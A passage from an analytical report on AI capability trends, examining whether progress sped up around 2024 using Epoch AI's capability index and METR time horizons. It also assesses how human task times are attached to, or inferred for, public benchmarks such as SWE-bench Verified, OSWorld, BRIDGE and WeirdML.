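Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalize the bent line for its two extra adjustable numbers. The bent line did better on both, and BIC, the stricter score, favoured it by about 5.7 to 1. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 record-setting AIs at random 2,000 times, and the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples.

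The size and date of the change are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. In earlier simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. The real speed-up was nearly that large, but its date is uncertain by 17 months because there are only 17 records in four years.

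At five points per doubling, the ECI's two slopes correspond to a horizon that doubles every 219 days before the bend and every 118 days after it. Those figures are close to METR's estimates of seven months and, for 2024 onward on TH1, 109 days. However, the five-point rule comes from comparing the ECI with METR's horizons, so the agreement is partly circular.

Growth before the bend was also uneven. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. It then gained only 1.5 points over the next 13 months. The pace since April 2024 is only slightly faster than the pace up to GPT-4, so much of the apparent acceleration depends on the slow year in between. Perhaps GPT-4 was unusually far ahead, and other AIs took a year to overtake it.

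Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the estimate of the early pace could be wrong, but it reports that leaving them out doesn't substantially change its conclusions. That is unsurprising, because without those scores the first line covers little except the flat year.

### The same bend in METR's horizons

METR's horizons stall at the same time. On TH1, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo has a horizon of 6.6 minutes, barely longer than the 5.4 minutes of the original GPT-4 from 13 months earlier. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to METR's horizons. The bend fell in October 2024, and growth was 40% faster after it, which would shorten the doubling time by 29%.

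This change is far smaller than the nearly eightfold one Korenblit found in METR's data. The starting date probably explains most of the difference. Korenblit's data begin with GPT-4, so his first line covers mainly the stall, while Epoch AI's list of METR horizons goes back to GPT-2 and includes the rapid growth before GPT-4. A figure such as "40% faster" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear when the slower period begins.

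Estimates of the bend's date also vary. Two individual analysts who fitted bent lines to METR's published horizons put it in February or March 2024, at least half a year before Epoch AI's date. One of them refitted the lines several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the AIs. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but about one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

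### Eight curves and four metrics

A speed-up can be described as a bend in the trend or as a smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's first analysis didn't test one against the other, but its April 2026 report does. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four metrics and compared how well they predicted AIs not yet in the data.

| Curve | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Constant within each of two groups, reasoning models and all others |
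| Piecewise line | Constant, or with one change if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but more and more gently |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises in a way that depends on a fitted exponent |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models are AIs that write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

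The first two metrics are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1. For the horizon, a straight line means ordinary exponential growth, and the exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The third metric is a mathematics index that uses the same exam model as before to combine competition problems with FrontierMath, a set of much harder questions. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which AIs write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

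Epoch AI tests a curve by fitting it to the AIs released up to a cutoff date and predicting the results of those released over the next six months. It then moves the cutoff forward by one AI and repeats the test. For METR's horizons, the first cutoff is January 2024. The main score is the root mean square error, which penalizes a few large misses more than many small ones. Epoch AI chose the forecast period in advance. It settled on six months because a shorter period would hardly be a forecast and a longer one would leave too little data.

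Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration, compared with a single straight line, on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models worked best across the three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so on METR's scale their time horizon doubled in a third to half the time.

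Epoch AI doesn't give a precise rate, because several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric. Moss's trend shapes also fitted METR's data about equally well. A six-month test is unlikely to distinguish such similar curves. For example, in six months a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by a factor of 2.6, and one that doubles every 196 days by a factor of 1.9. A single unusually good or bad release can hide that difference.

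The overall result held up when Epoch AI changed the data. It used only record-setting AIs, then only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also filled in the days between records with a sloping line, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Finally, it dropped AIs or short periods from the data to see whether a different curve would rank first. Epoch AI presents that last check as a rough guide to which curves are close to the best, not as a formal statistical test.

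The test fits each curve without data on later AIs, but the people who chose the curves already knew about those AIs. Nobody forecasting in January 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because no company had released a reasoning model yet. The split's success shows that it describes the past two years well, but is weaker evidence that it will predict the next two.

One of the three agreeing metrics is METR's own time horizon, so it can't independently confirm METR's result. The other two share benchmarks, because the mathematics tests are largely a subset of the tests in the ECI. Epoch AI has therefore added the equivalent of roughly one and a half new measurements, which is still more than any refit of METR's data can add.

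### The metric that didn't speed up

WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests the test's conditions may explain this. AIs get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused on that kind of work in their recent reinforcement learning, which trains AIs by rewarding successful answers.

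If that explanation is right, the speed-up depends on what developers choose to train for, and METR's recent doubling time may not apply to work they have neglected. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of AIs from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a real speed-up. This one exception is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

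At first sight, the dates don't match. The best-fitting breakpoint in the ECI comes five months before o1-preview's release on 12 September 2024, and Epoch AI's interval for the breakpoint ends on 19 August, still before the release.

A one-off jump could account for the gap. The two lines in Epoch AI's first analysis have to meet, so they can't show a jump. If reasoning models started above the old trend and then climbed faster, their line, extended backward, would meet the old one before any of them existed. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a jump of about three points would put the bend five months too early. A jump that size is plausible, since o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, beat the previous ECI record by four points.

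However, some AIs without long chains of reasoning also seem to belong to the faster period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had a TH1 horizon of 19 minutes, about twice that of the best earlier GPT-4 version. It was especially good at programming, and some observers suspect that Anthropic had already trained it with a lot of reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI itself says that the split between reasoning models and the rest isn't clean. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, let AIs spend more computing power on each answer, and released models that write out their reasoning. Comparing the two groups captures all three changes together, so it can't show which one mattered or whether the faster pace will last if one of them stops producing gains.

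### Could the tests have caused the bend?

A critic of these scales has raised the more basic objection that the ECI and METR's time horizon may both have started rising faster in 2024 because harder tests measure progress differently, even if the AIs kept improving at the same rate. If so, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement does little to confirm that AI progress sped up.

The argument about the ECI starts with the many new benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onward. Most of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Suppose AIs steadily gain 5 points a year in factual knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks shift 80% of the weight to reasoning, the index rises by 13 points a year, although neither skill is improving faster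 than before.

The critic found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small improvement in an AI produces a large rise in its score. The ratio is about two without a setting in Epoch AI's method that restrains the slopes.

Steeper slopes alone shouldn't distort the index's trend, because Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's slope and corrects for it. But the correction assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. It also needs AIs with informative scores on both old and new benchmarks, and few such AIs exist. If either condition fails badly enough, the index can show a change of pace that didn't happen.

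METR gives every AI the same tasks, so in its data the objection concerns the shift from the single-step SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST ones. If an AI's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises by 5 percentage points on one-step tasks but by 25 on ten-step tasks, from 35% to 60%. AIs that improve steadily would therefore seem to improve faster once they had mastered the SWAA tasks and started to solve more of the HCAST ones.

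The timing roughly fits, since the GPT-4 versions of 2023 and early 2024 solved 35–40% of TH1, and SWAA makes up 39% of its tasks. AIs from that period may have been near the point where SWAA and HCAST meet, though they failed some SWAA tasks and solved some HCAST ones. A difference in slope between the two sets would also help explain why METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell when Barry changed the model's failures on short tasks to successes.

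The other two metrics also fit the objection, but loosely. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, and it doesn't bend. The mathematics index has one component from before 2024, with a slope 30–40% lower than those of the later components, and the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's. This could easily be coincidence, because there are so few metrics and the bends were compared partly by eye.

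The critic also accepts that the case is far from conclusive. AI progress could really have sped up even if newer benchmarks have steeper slopes. Older benchmarks could have gentler slopes only because most of the AIs in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

Some existing results count against the objection as it applies to METR's horizons. Moss's model gives every task its own slope, so sharper HCAST tasks shouldn't by themselves bend the trend. Korenblit built on that model and still found a bend, though the bent trend fitted only slightly better than a straight line.

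The flat year after GPT-4 is also difficult to explain as a distortion of the scale. On TH1.1, METR's estimates for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are almost identical. A distorted scale can change the size of a gain, but it can't separate two AIs that tie. The tie could still be due to chance, since the uncertainty around each estimate is wide enough to hide a real improvement.

A more direct test would drop the SWAA tasks and fit a trend from GPT-4 onward to the longer tasks alone. The trend should be close to straight if the join caused the bend, but should still bend if AIs really sped up. METR has released the data needed for this test, although the earliest AIs solved so few of the longer tasks that estimates of their time horizons would be rough.

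A reader of the critic's argument proposed calculating the ECI by scoring each AI only on benchmarks that existed before its release. If the bend disappeared under this rule, the newer benchmarks probably caused it. The critic expects the bend to survive in a slightly weaker form, but wouldn't take that as proof of a real acceleration. This is a little one-sided, because if the bend survives a test that could have removed it, we should be more confident in it.

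Another option is to rebuild the index from benchmarks that have similar slopes and cover the years on both sides of 2024. That would address the difference in slope but not the shift towards reasoning. The shift may not be a flaw, though, because if harder work demands more reasoning, an index should give reasoning more weight as AIs improve. The faster rise would then reflect something useful.

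The objection casts doubt on the comparison between the slow period and the fast one, but it matters less for METR's doubling time. Nearly all the leading AIs since mid-2024 have horizons well inside the range of HCAST tasks, so the join has little effect on the rate of improvement from one to the next. The recent rate is still the relevant one for forecasting how quickly AIs are getting better at tasks of an hour or more, even if the earlier slow rate was partly an illusion.

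## What happens when human times are attached to public benchmarks?

On most public benchmarks with human times attached, AIs' time horizons double every two to six months, which is close to METR's rate on its own suite. The horizons differ much more between benchmarks than the doubling times do. In the first half of 2025, leading AIs had horizons of roughly one to three hours on mathematics, science and programming questions, but only about two minutes on tasks that involve using a computer's screen or web pages.

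METR did most of this analysis itself, though, and for some benchmarks its method could produce such a doubling time whatever the tasks were.

### Real software issues

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An AI has to fix each issue, and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI had annotators sort the issues into four bands by how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The bands are under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours.

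Kwa and colleagues needed a single time for each issue, so they took the geometric mean of each band's two ends. The band from one to four hours, for example, becomes √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes, the band below it 30 minutes, and the shortest band 3.9 minutes. They set the upper end of the longest band at 16 hours, which hardly matters because only three issues fall in it. They then fitted METR's usual success curves to published results for six AIs.

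| AI | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | 50% horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

The time horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for AIs released in 2024. In the 13 months between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, it grew 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified and less than fivefold on METR's tasks.

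A small test suggests that the annotators' times may be too short for the easier issues. Kwa and colleagues paid contractors to fix six of the issues and timed them. Four issues from the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes used in the analysis. Two issues from the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours, close to the 120 minutes used. The annotators had imagined someone who knew the code, but the contractors were new to it. If a newcomer needs half an hour to get to know the code, regardless of the issue, that would multiply the short times but barely change the long ones.

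An error like this is large enough to explain the whole gap. The annotators estimated that issues in the one-to-four-hour band take 31 times as long as the shortest ones (4.9 doublings), but the contractors took only four times as long (two doublings). If the error shrinks steadily between those two bands, each doubling on the annotators' scale equals only 0.4 of a doubling on the contractors' scale. The 5.4 doublings between GPT-4 and o1 then become 2.2, the same as on METR's tasks. With only six timed issues, such a close match is partly luck. Still, the 70-day figure is poor evidence that AIs were improving faster than METR's suite showed.

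METR returned to the benchmark in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which covers 95 of the issues and five newer AIs. Judged by the automated tests, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also asked four of the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the fixes that had passed. By their standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 8 minutes.

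The pass mark can change the measured time horizon by a factor of six or more. It is unclear whether it also changes the growth rate. METR's 95% interval for the difference between the two doubling times runs from −158 months to +2 months, which METR says is too wide to take seriously. The issues cover a narrow range of lengths, so the length at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time often falls outside that range.

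### Human times from the code's history

One LessWrong commenter used the timestamps on commits, which are saved changes to a project, to estimate how long the issues on SWE-bench Verified took people. The work is unpublished and described only in a short sketch in the comments on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, an April 2026 post.

The commenter corrected the timestamps for pauses, assumed the times were log-normally distributed, and gave every AI the average slope of METR's curves. Each AI's total score then corresponded to one horizon. The horizons grew exponentially, with doubling times similar to METR's. Different assumptions about the human times changed the horizons but not the trend.

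This would be valuable outside evidence, since timestamps record actual work rather than annotators' guesses. But the commenter gave no figure for the doubling time and released no data or code, so nobody can check how similar the trends are.

The method also works less well for the newest AIs. The commenter converted Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% to a horizon of 6 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% to 34.4 hours. Another reader calculated that this would imply a doubling time of about 24 days. The commenter had held the analysis back because nobody knows the highest score an AI can legitimately reach. If 6% of the issues were impossible to pass, Mythos would have solved 99.9% of the rest, and its horizon would be far longer. A third reader objected that OpenAI had called the benchmark contaminated, meaning that AIs may have seen some of the answers in training.

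### METR's comparison of nine fields of work and play

In July 2025 METR applied the time-horizon method to nine public benchmarks and to records of Tesla's self-driving software. It relied on published scores and ran almost no new tests. It took the human times from whatever sources it could find.

| Source of tasks | What the AI does | Where the human times come from |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software issues | Annotators' time bands |
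| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming puzzles | A researcher's typical times in interview practice: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
| MATH | Solves competition mathematics problems | The same researcher's times on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Sits practice versions of a US mathematics contest | A guess at how contestants divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers hard science questions | The average of two experts' times, supplied with the benchmark |
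| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | Lengths of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Operates websites | Published records of people doing the tasks |
| RLBench | Controls a simulated robot arm | Lengths of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Answers questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Drives a car | Distance between driver takeovers, converted at assumed speeds |

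The researcher in the table is Thomas Kwa, who also drew on his own experience of the AIME contest. Three of the benchmarks therefore depend heavily on one person's sense of how long problems take, and an error in his estimates could skew all three in the same direction.

METR also lengthened the times on tasks that people often fail. People completed 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks, so METR divided every time by 0.7236, which turns ten minutes into almost 14. The adjusted time estimates how long a series of people would spend in total until one of them succeeded. METR didn't make this adjustment on its own suite, so the horizons from that suite may look slightly short by comparison.

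### From a score to a horizon

When a benchmark publishes results for each task, or for groups such as LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard problems, METR uses maximum likelihood to find the horizon and slope that make the observed scores most probable. On multiple-choice questions, it also accounts for lucky guesses.

For other benchmarks, only a total score is published, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. So METR assumes a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and searches for the horizon that reproduces that score.

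An AI scores 62% on a hypothetical benchmark where a third of the tasks take people 8 minutes, a third take 32 minutes and a third take 128 minutes. A horizon of 32 minutes would give success rates of 77%, 50% and 23% on the three groups. The average is 50%, which is too low. A horizon of 128 minutes would give 92%, 77% and 50%, and the average of 73% is too high. A horizon of 64 minutes would give 86%, 65% and 35%, which average 62%, so the AI's horizon is 64 minutes.

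METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, using only the total scores. The resulting horizons were all within a factor of two of those from the usual method, and most were within 25%. But the slope of 0.6 comes from that suite, so the shortcut should work best there.

### Similar rates, different levels

METR then fitted a trend to the record-setting AIs on each benchmark.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
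|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Mathematics, science and programming questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not a benchmark score | About 20 months |
| Video questions (Video-MME) | Excluded | Excluded |

Time horizons on METR's suite grow at a rate in the middle of the range for mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. The time horizon on Mock AIME grew among the fastest, doubling about every three months. METR had detailed enough results to fit the slopes on Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, so this agreement is fairly good evidence that its own tasks aren't unusual.

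Time-horizon estimates from public benchmarks still depend on the human times assigned to the problems. On LiveCodeBench, METR assumed that hard problems take five times as long as easy ones, and the fitted slopes were much steeper than on its own suite. METR calculated that hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long for the slopes to match, and thought this unlikely. If hard problems did take that long, the horizons would also be stretched, and the doubling time would be less than half as long.

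Time horizons for computer use differ mainly in level. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take almost two years at four months each, so METR describes computer use as about two years behind. OSWorld's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined, which may explain part of the gap. But inaccurate clicking wouldn't explain the similar gap on WebArena, where AIs can read a page's underlying structure.

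Driving is the clearest exception to the growth trend. METR counts an hour without a driver takeover as success at an hour-long task, and on that measure the time horizon of Tesla's software doubled only 0.6 times a year. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but couldn't get comparable data, so the slow rate may reflect Tesla more than the field.

### What the assumed slope can produce by itself

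METR's proposed follow-up experiments include collecting task-level results on OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench, so these appear to be the benchmarks whose estimates relied on the assumed slope. On these benchmarks, a doubling time close to METR's is much weaker evidence.

Suppose all the tasks on a benchmark take people about the same time. An AI that improves from 20% to 80% adds 2.77 to its log-odds of success. At an assumed slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling, that is 4.6 doublings of the horizon. If AIs take one to two years to improve that much, the doubling time is between 2.6 and 5.2 months. This would happen even if human time had nothing to do with how hard the tasks were for AIs. Exponential growth can also result from the assumed slope, which converts any steady rise in log-odds into steady doubling.

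If the real slope on OSWorld were 1.2, its horizon would be growing about half as fast as METR's method suggests, and if it were 0.3, about twice as fast. The large difference in level is harder to attribute to the assumed slope, since AIs were failing many computer tasks that take people only minutes.

METR checked the shortcut of estimating horizons from total scores alone against detailed results on three outside benchmarks, and the shortcut made growth look faster each time. On LiveCodeBench, the real slope was much steeper than the assumed 0.6, so the shortcut overestimated the horizons of high-scoring AIs. METR attributes the discrepancy on the AIME contest to missing scores for AIs from early 2024. Three comparisons are too few to establish a general bias, but they give reason to suspect that doubling times based only on total scores are too short.

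### Where the method breaks down

On Video-MME, AI accuracy falls slowly as videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of the questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the short videos average about a minute, the slope is only about 0.15. Extending the curve until success falls to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the benchmark.

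METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half of the AIs have slopes below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, so small changes in score produce large changes in horizon. Raising a score from 50% to 80% doubles the horizon 2.3 times at a slope of 0.6, but 5.5 times at a slope of 0.25.

The length of a video is also a poor substitute for human time, because a person can skip to the relevant part. METR therefore ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the stretches of video needed for each answer. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of the relevant footage, a drop that could be due to chance. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. Nobody had timed people answering the questions, so human time might still predict difficulty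 better than footage does.

METR's rule for excluding benchmarks is sensible, but it can't exclude benchmarks that have only total scores, because METR assumes a slope of 0.6 for them. OSWorld could therefore have the same problem as Video-MME, and METR's method wouldn't reveal it.

### Newer benchmarks and human times

Holmes and Schmitt's Project Euler study is the best outside update so far. It fits a separate slope for each AI, so it doesn't rely on METR's assumption. The strongest AIs it tested had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours in April 2026, and the record horizon doubled about every 75 days. That is a little faster than METR's 89 days for 2024 onward, but the difference is no larger than the difference between METR's two suites.

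The human times are real records, though not from a controlled test. Project Euler starts its clock when it publishes a problem, even if a solver begins the next day. Using only the five fastest solvers limits this error but compares the AIs with exceptionally quick people. A broader group would take longer, which would lengthen the AIs' horizons. Holmes and Schmitt call the doubling time descriptive, and it is less certain than the horizons because older AIs attempted only the earlier problems.

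For computer use, METR's 2025 level is out of date. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 leading agents solved more than 85% of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. In the original 2024 tests, the best AI solved 12% of tasks and people solved 72%. With METR's assumed slope and tasks of similar length, going from 12% to 85% is about six doublings of the time horizon in a little over two years, or one every four to five months. But the assumed slope can create this kind of agreement, because a slope of 1.2 would give only three doublings.

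OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. The best setup fully completed 20.6% of them. Full completion means passing every checkpoint in a task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. If all the tasks took 1.6 hours, a slope of 0.6 would put the 50% horizon at about 20 minutes. That is far longer than METR's two-minute figure from 2025 but about 36 times shorter than METR's original 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A slope of 0.3 would put the horizon at about four minutes.

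The choice of slope matters here because human time seems to be a weaker guide to how hard these tasks are for AIs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, counts tasks as easy for people if they take under 30 minutes. Only 11.1% of those were also easy for AIs, while 44.4% were hard. These percentages would fit a group of just nine tasks, so they may be very imprecise. AIs used more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success didn't follow human time as closely. The paper attributes this partly to the demands of reading and operating a screen, and concludes that trends from software tasks only partly apply to computer use.

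*BRIDGE* points out that new benchmarks appear faster than anyone can time people on them. Some analysts therefore have AI models predict the human times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* takes this approach and finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months, but it puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's original estimate.

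## Can human times be estimated instead of measured?

Estimated human times are good enough to show that AIs' time horizons grow exponentially, but they leave the length of any one horizon uncertain by a factor of several. Two outside analyses from 2026 estimated human times without timing anyone. BRIDGE infers them from the pattern of AIs' successes and failures, and gets a doubling time of about six months. The WeirdML analysis uses AI models' estimates of how long people would take, and gets 4.8 months. METR's own doubling times for AIs released since 2023 are 5.4 months on TH1 and 4.3 months on TH1.1.

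Most of METR's longest tasks have estimated times too, so the newest AIs' horizons will probably depend more and more on estimates.

### From AI results to human times

*BRIDGE*, a paper by a team that includes several researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, starts with a large grid that has one row per task and one column per AI. Each filled cell records a success or a failure. The results come from METR's TH1 data, the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and the team's own runs, and they fill 51% of the cells. Where METR has several runs for a cell, the paper counts a success if at least half of them succeeded.

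They then fit the same two-parameter exam model that Moss used. This step doesn't use human times. A task gets a high difficulty estimate if only the most capable AIs solve it.

Next, the team takes METR's tasks, whose human times are known, and fits a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line has an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. Suppose a task of difficulty 0 takes people 30 minutes. A task of difficulty 2 would then take 30 × 2.26², or about two and a half hours, and one of difficulty −1 would take about 13 minutes.

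Once the line is fixed, the team can use it to estimate how long any task takes humans, provided enough AIs have tried the task. They did this for four other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the AI does | What counts as success | Inferred human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software issues | The automated tests pass | Mostly 1 minute to 1 hour |
| MLE-bench (38 of its 75 contests) | Enters machine-learning contests | Three separate marks: a valid entry, a score above the median, any medal | Under a minute to several hours for a valid entry, mostly 4 to 64 hours for a medal |
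| GDPval | Does professional tasks from 44 occupations | Another AI gives it at least 4 out of 5 | Most often 4 to 15 minutes |
| Cybench | Solves hacking contests | It finds the hidden text | Close to the recorded human times |

### Do the inferred times match real ones?

The team could compare its inferred times with human times only on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times rise with each of the annotators' time bands and match the bands much better than three alternatives did. One alternative calculated difficulty from the share of AIs that solved each task. It made tasks look too short, probably because AIs as weak as GPT-2 attempted METR's tasks, while mostly newer AIs attempted the tasks in the newer benchmarks. The same success rate therefore means a harder task on the newer benchmarks. The other two alternatives were Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5.2's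 guesses from the task descriptions, which were too close together to separate the longer bands.

BRIDGE's estimates matched the bands, but a method that recovered METR-style times should have overshot the under-15-minute band, because METR's contractors took about half an hour on issues from it. The contractors tried only four such issues, too few to settle whether BRIDGE's estimates are too short. They plausibly could be. If AIs saw some of SWE-bench's answers in training, the issues would look easier than they are, and BRIDGE would underestimate the human time they require.

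On Cybench, the researchers compared their inferred times with how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in the original contest. The inferred times were within a factor of two for 92.3% of the challenges, but the R² was only 0.45. This could happen if most of the challenges took people similar amounts of time, in which case one fixed guess would also often be within a factor of two. It could also happen if a few predictions were far off. The researchers left out every challenge that no AI had solved, so the check doesn't cover the hardest ones, where estimates would be most useful.

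The MLE-bench results put winning a medal at far more work than submitting a valid entry. This looks sensible, but it was almost inevitable, because an AI that wins a medal has also submitted a valid entry.

The estimate of 4 to 15 minutes for GDPval tasks is harder to believe. It seems short for tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed to resemble their real work. Lenient marking may explain it. The AI judge had no expert's answer for comparison, and a score of 4 meant only that the work was close to meeting the requirements. If the judge was too lenient, the tasks would look easier for AIs than they were, and the method would then underestimate how long they take people.

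The plateau in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is also a problem for estimating human times, because a 3-minute task and a 25-minute task can be about equally difficult. BRIDGE's estimates for many SWE-bench Verified and GDPval tasks fall in this range.

### How METR's times shape the six-month figure

To get a trend, the team picks the most capable AI in each two-month period. Its ability is the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time, and the line converts that difficulty into a human time. The resulting horizons double about every six months and reach roughly two hours in late 2025. At an 80% success rate, the latest horizon is about 40 minutes, and the paper gives the doubling time as six months in one place and seven in another.

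The paper is only partly right to present this as independent validation of METR's trend, because METR's human times set the scale and an error in them would change the result. Human time is multiplied by 2.26 for each unit of difficulty, so it doubles every 0.85 units. The AIs gained about that much ability every six months, or 1.7 units a year. If METR overestimated the human times for its long tasks and the true factor is 2, a doubling takes a full unit, and the same AI results give a doubling time of seven months instead of six.

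The paper also uses METR's trend to argue for the straight line. It reasons that if ability rises steadily over time while METR's horizons grow exponentially, then ability, and therefore difficulty, must rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. The good fit on METR's tasks supports the line separately, but the line turns any steady rise in ability into exponential growth in horizons, as in Moss's model.

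BRIDGE does test whether AIs improve at a similar pace when other tasks are added to METR's. METR's trend could have failed this test, because if METR's suite suited recent training methods unusually well, ability on the combined tasks should have grown noticeably more slowly.

However, the old and new AIs have few tasks in common. None of the AIs released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet has METR results in the grid, and only six AIs have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. Putting the two sets of tasks on one scale depends mostly on those six. The team tested the effect of missing results by deleting some at random, and the difficulty ranking hardly changed even with half of them gone (a correlation of 0.97). But random gaps are easier to handle than the actual gaps, which are systematic because the strongest AIs never attempted the tasks with known human times.

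This may explain why the horizons are shorter than METR's. The most capable AI in the grid, Claude Opus 4.5, has a horizon of about two hours, while METR estimates about five. Its only results in the grid come from SWE-bench Verified, where just three issues should take an engineer more than four hours, so there is little evidence of how well it handles long tasks.

### Asking AIs how long people would take

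*WeirdML* is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, an AI has to train a program to recognise which of five shapes is hidden among 512 points on a plane. In another, the program has to predict who won a chess game between beginners from the list of moves. One researcher outside METR built the benchmark and did the time-horizon analysis, but METR helps pay for running the AIs, so the work isn't entirely independent.

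*WeirdML Time Horizons* used AI estimates of human times because timing people was too expensive. It asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a typical AI researcher, working alone without AI help, would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each problem. Each score level counts as a separate task with its own human time, so the 17 problems become 85 tasks. The analysis then fits a logistic curve for each AI, much as METR does.

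Here are some of the horizons next to METR's. METR's figures come from TH1, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The two GPT-4 figures are for versions released three months apart.

| AI | WeirdML horizon | 95% interval | METR's horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 minutes | 4 to 51 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 hours | 16 minutes to 2.3 hours | 6.4 minutes | 10 |
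| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.9 hours | 59 minutes to 3.5 hours | 18 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 8.6 to 24.1 hours | 2.3 hours | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours | 21.6 to 62.4 hours | 12 hours | 3 |

The horizon grew 94-fold from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is about 6.6 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. The author's fit to all ten record-setting AIs gives 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, so the endpoints lie close to the overall trend.

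He compares this with METR's seven months, but his data start in 2023, and METR's figures for that period are a better match. Both fall inside his interval. He sees no bend in 2024, and Epoch AI saw none in the benchmark's raw scores, but he has too few AIs from before 2024 to draw a firm conclusion from that.

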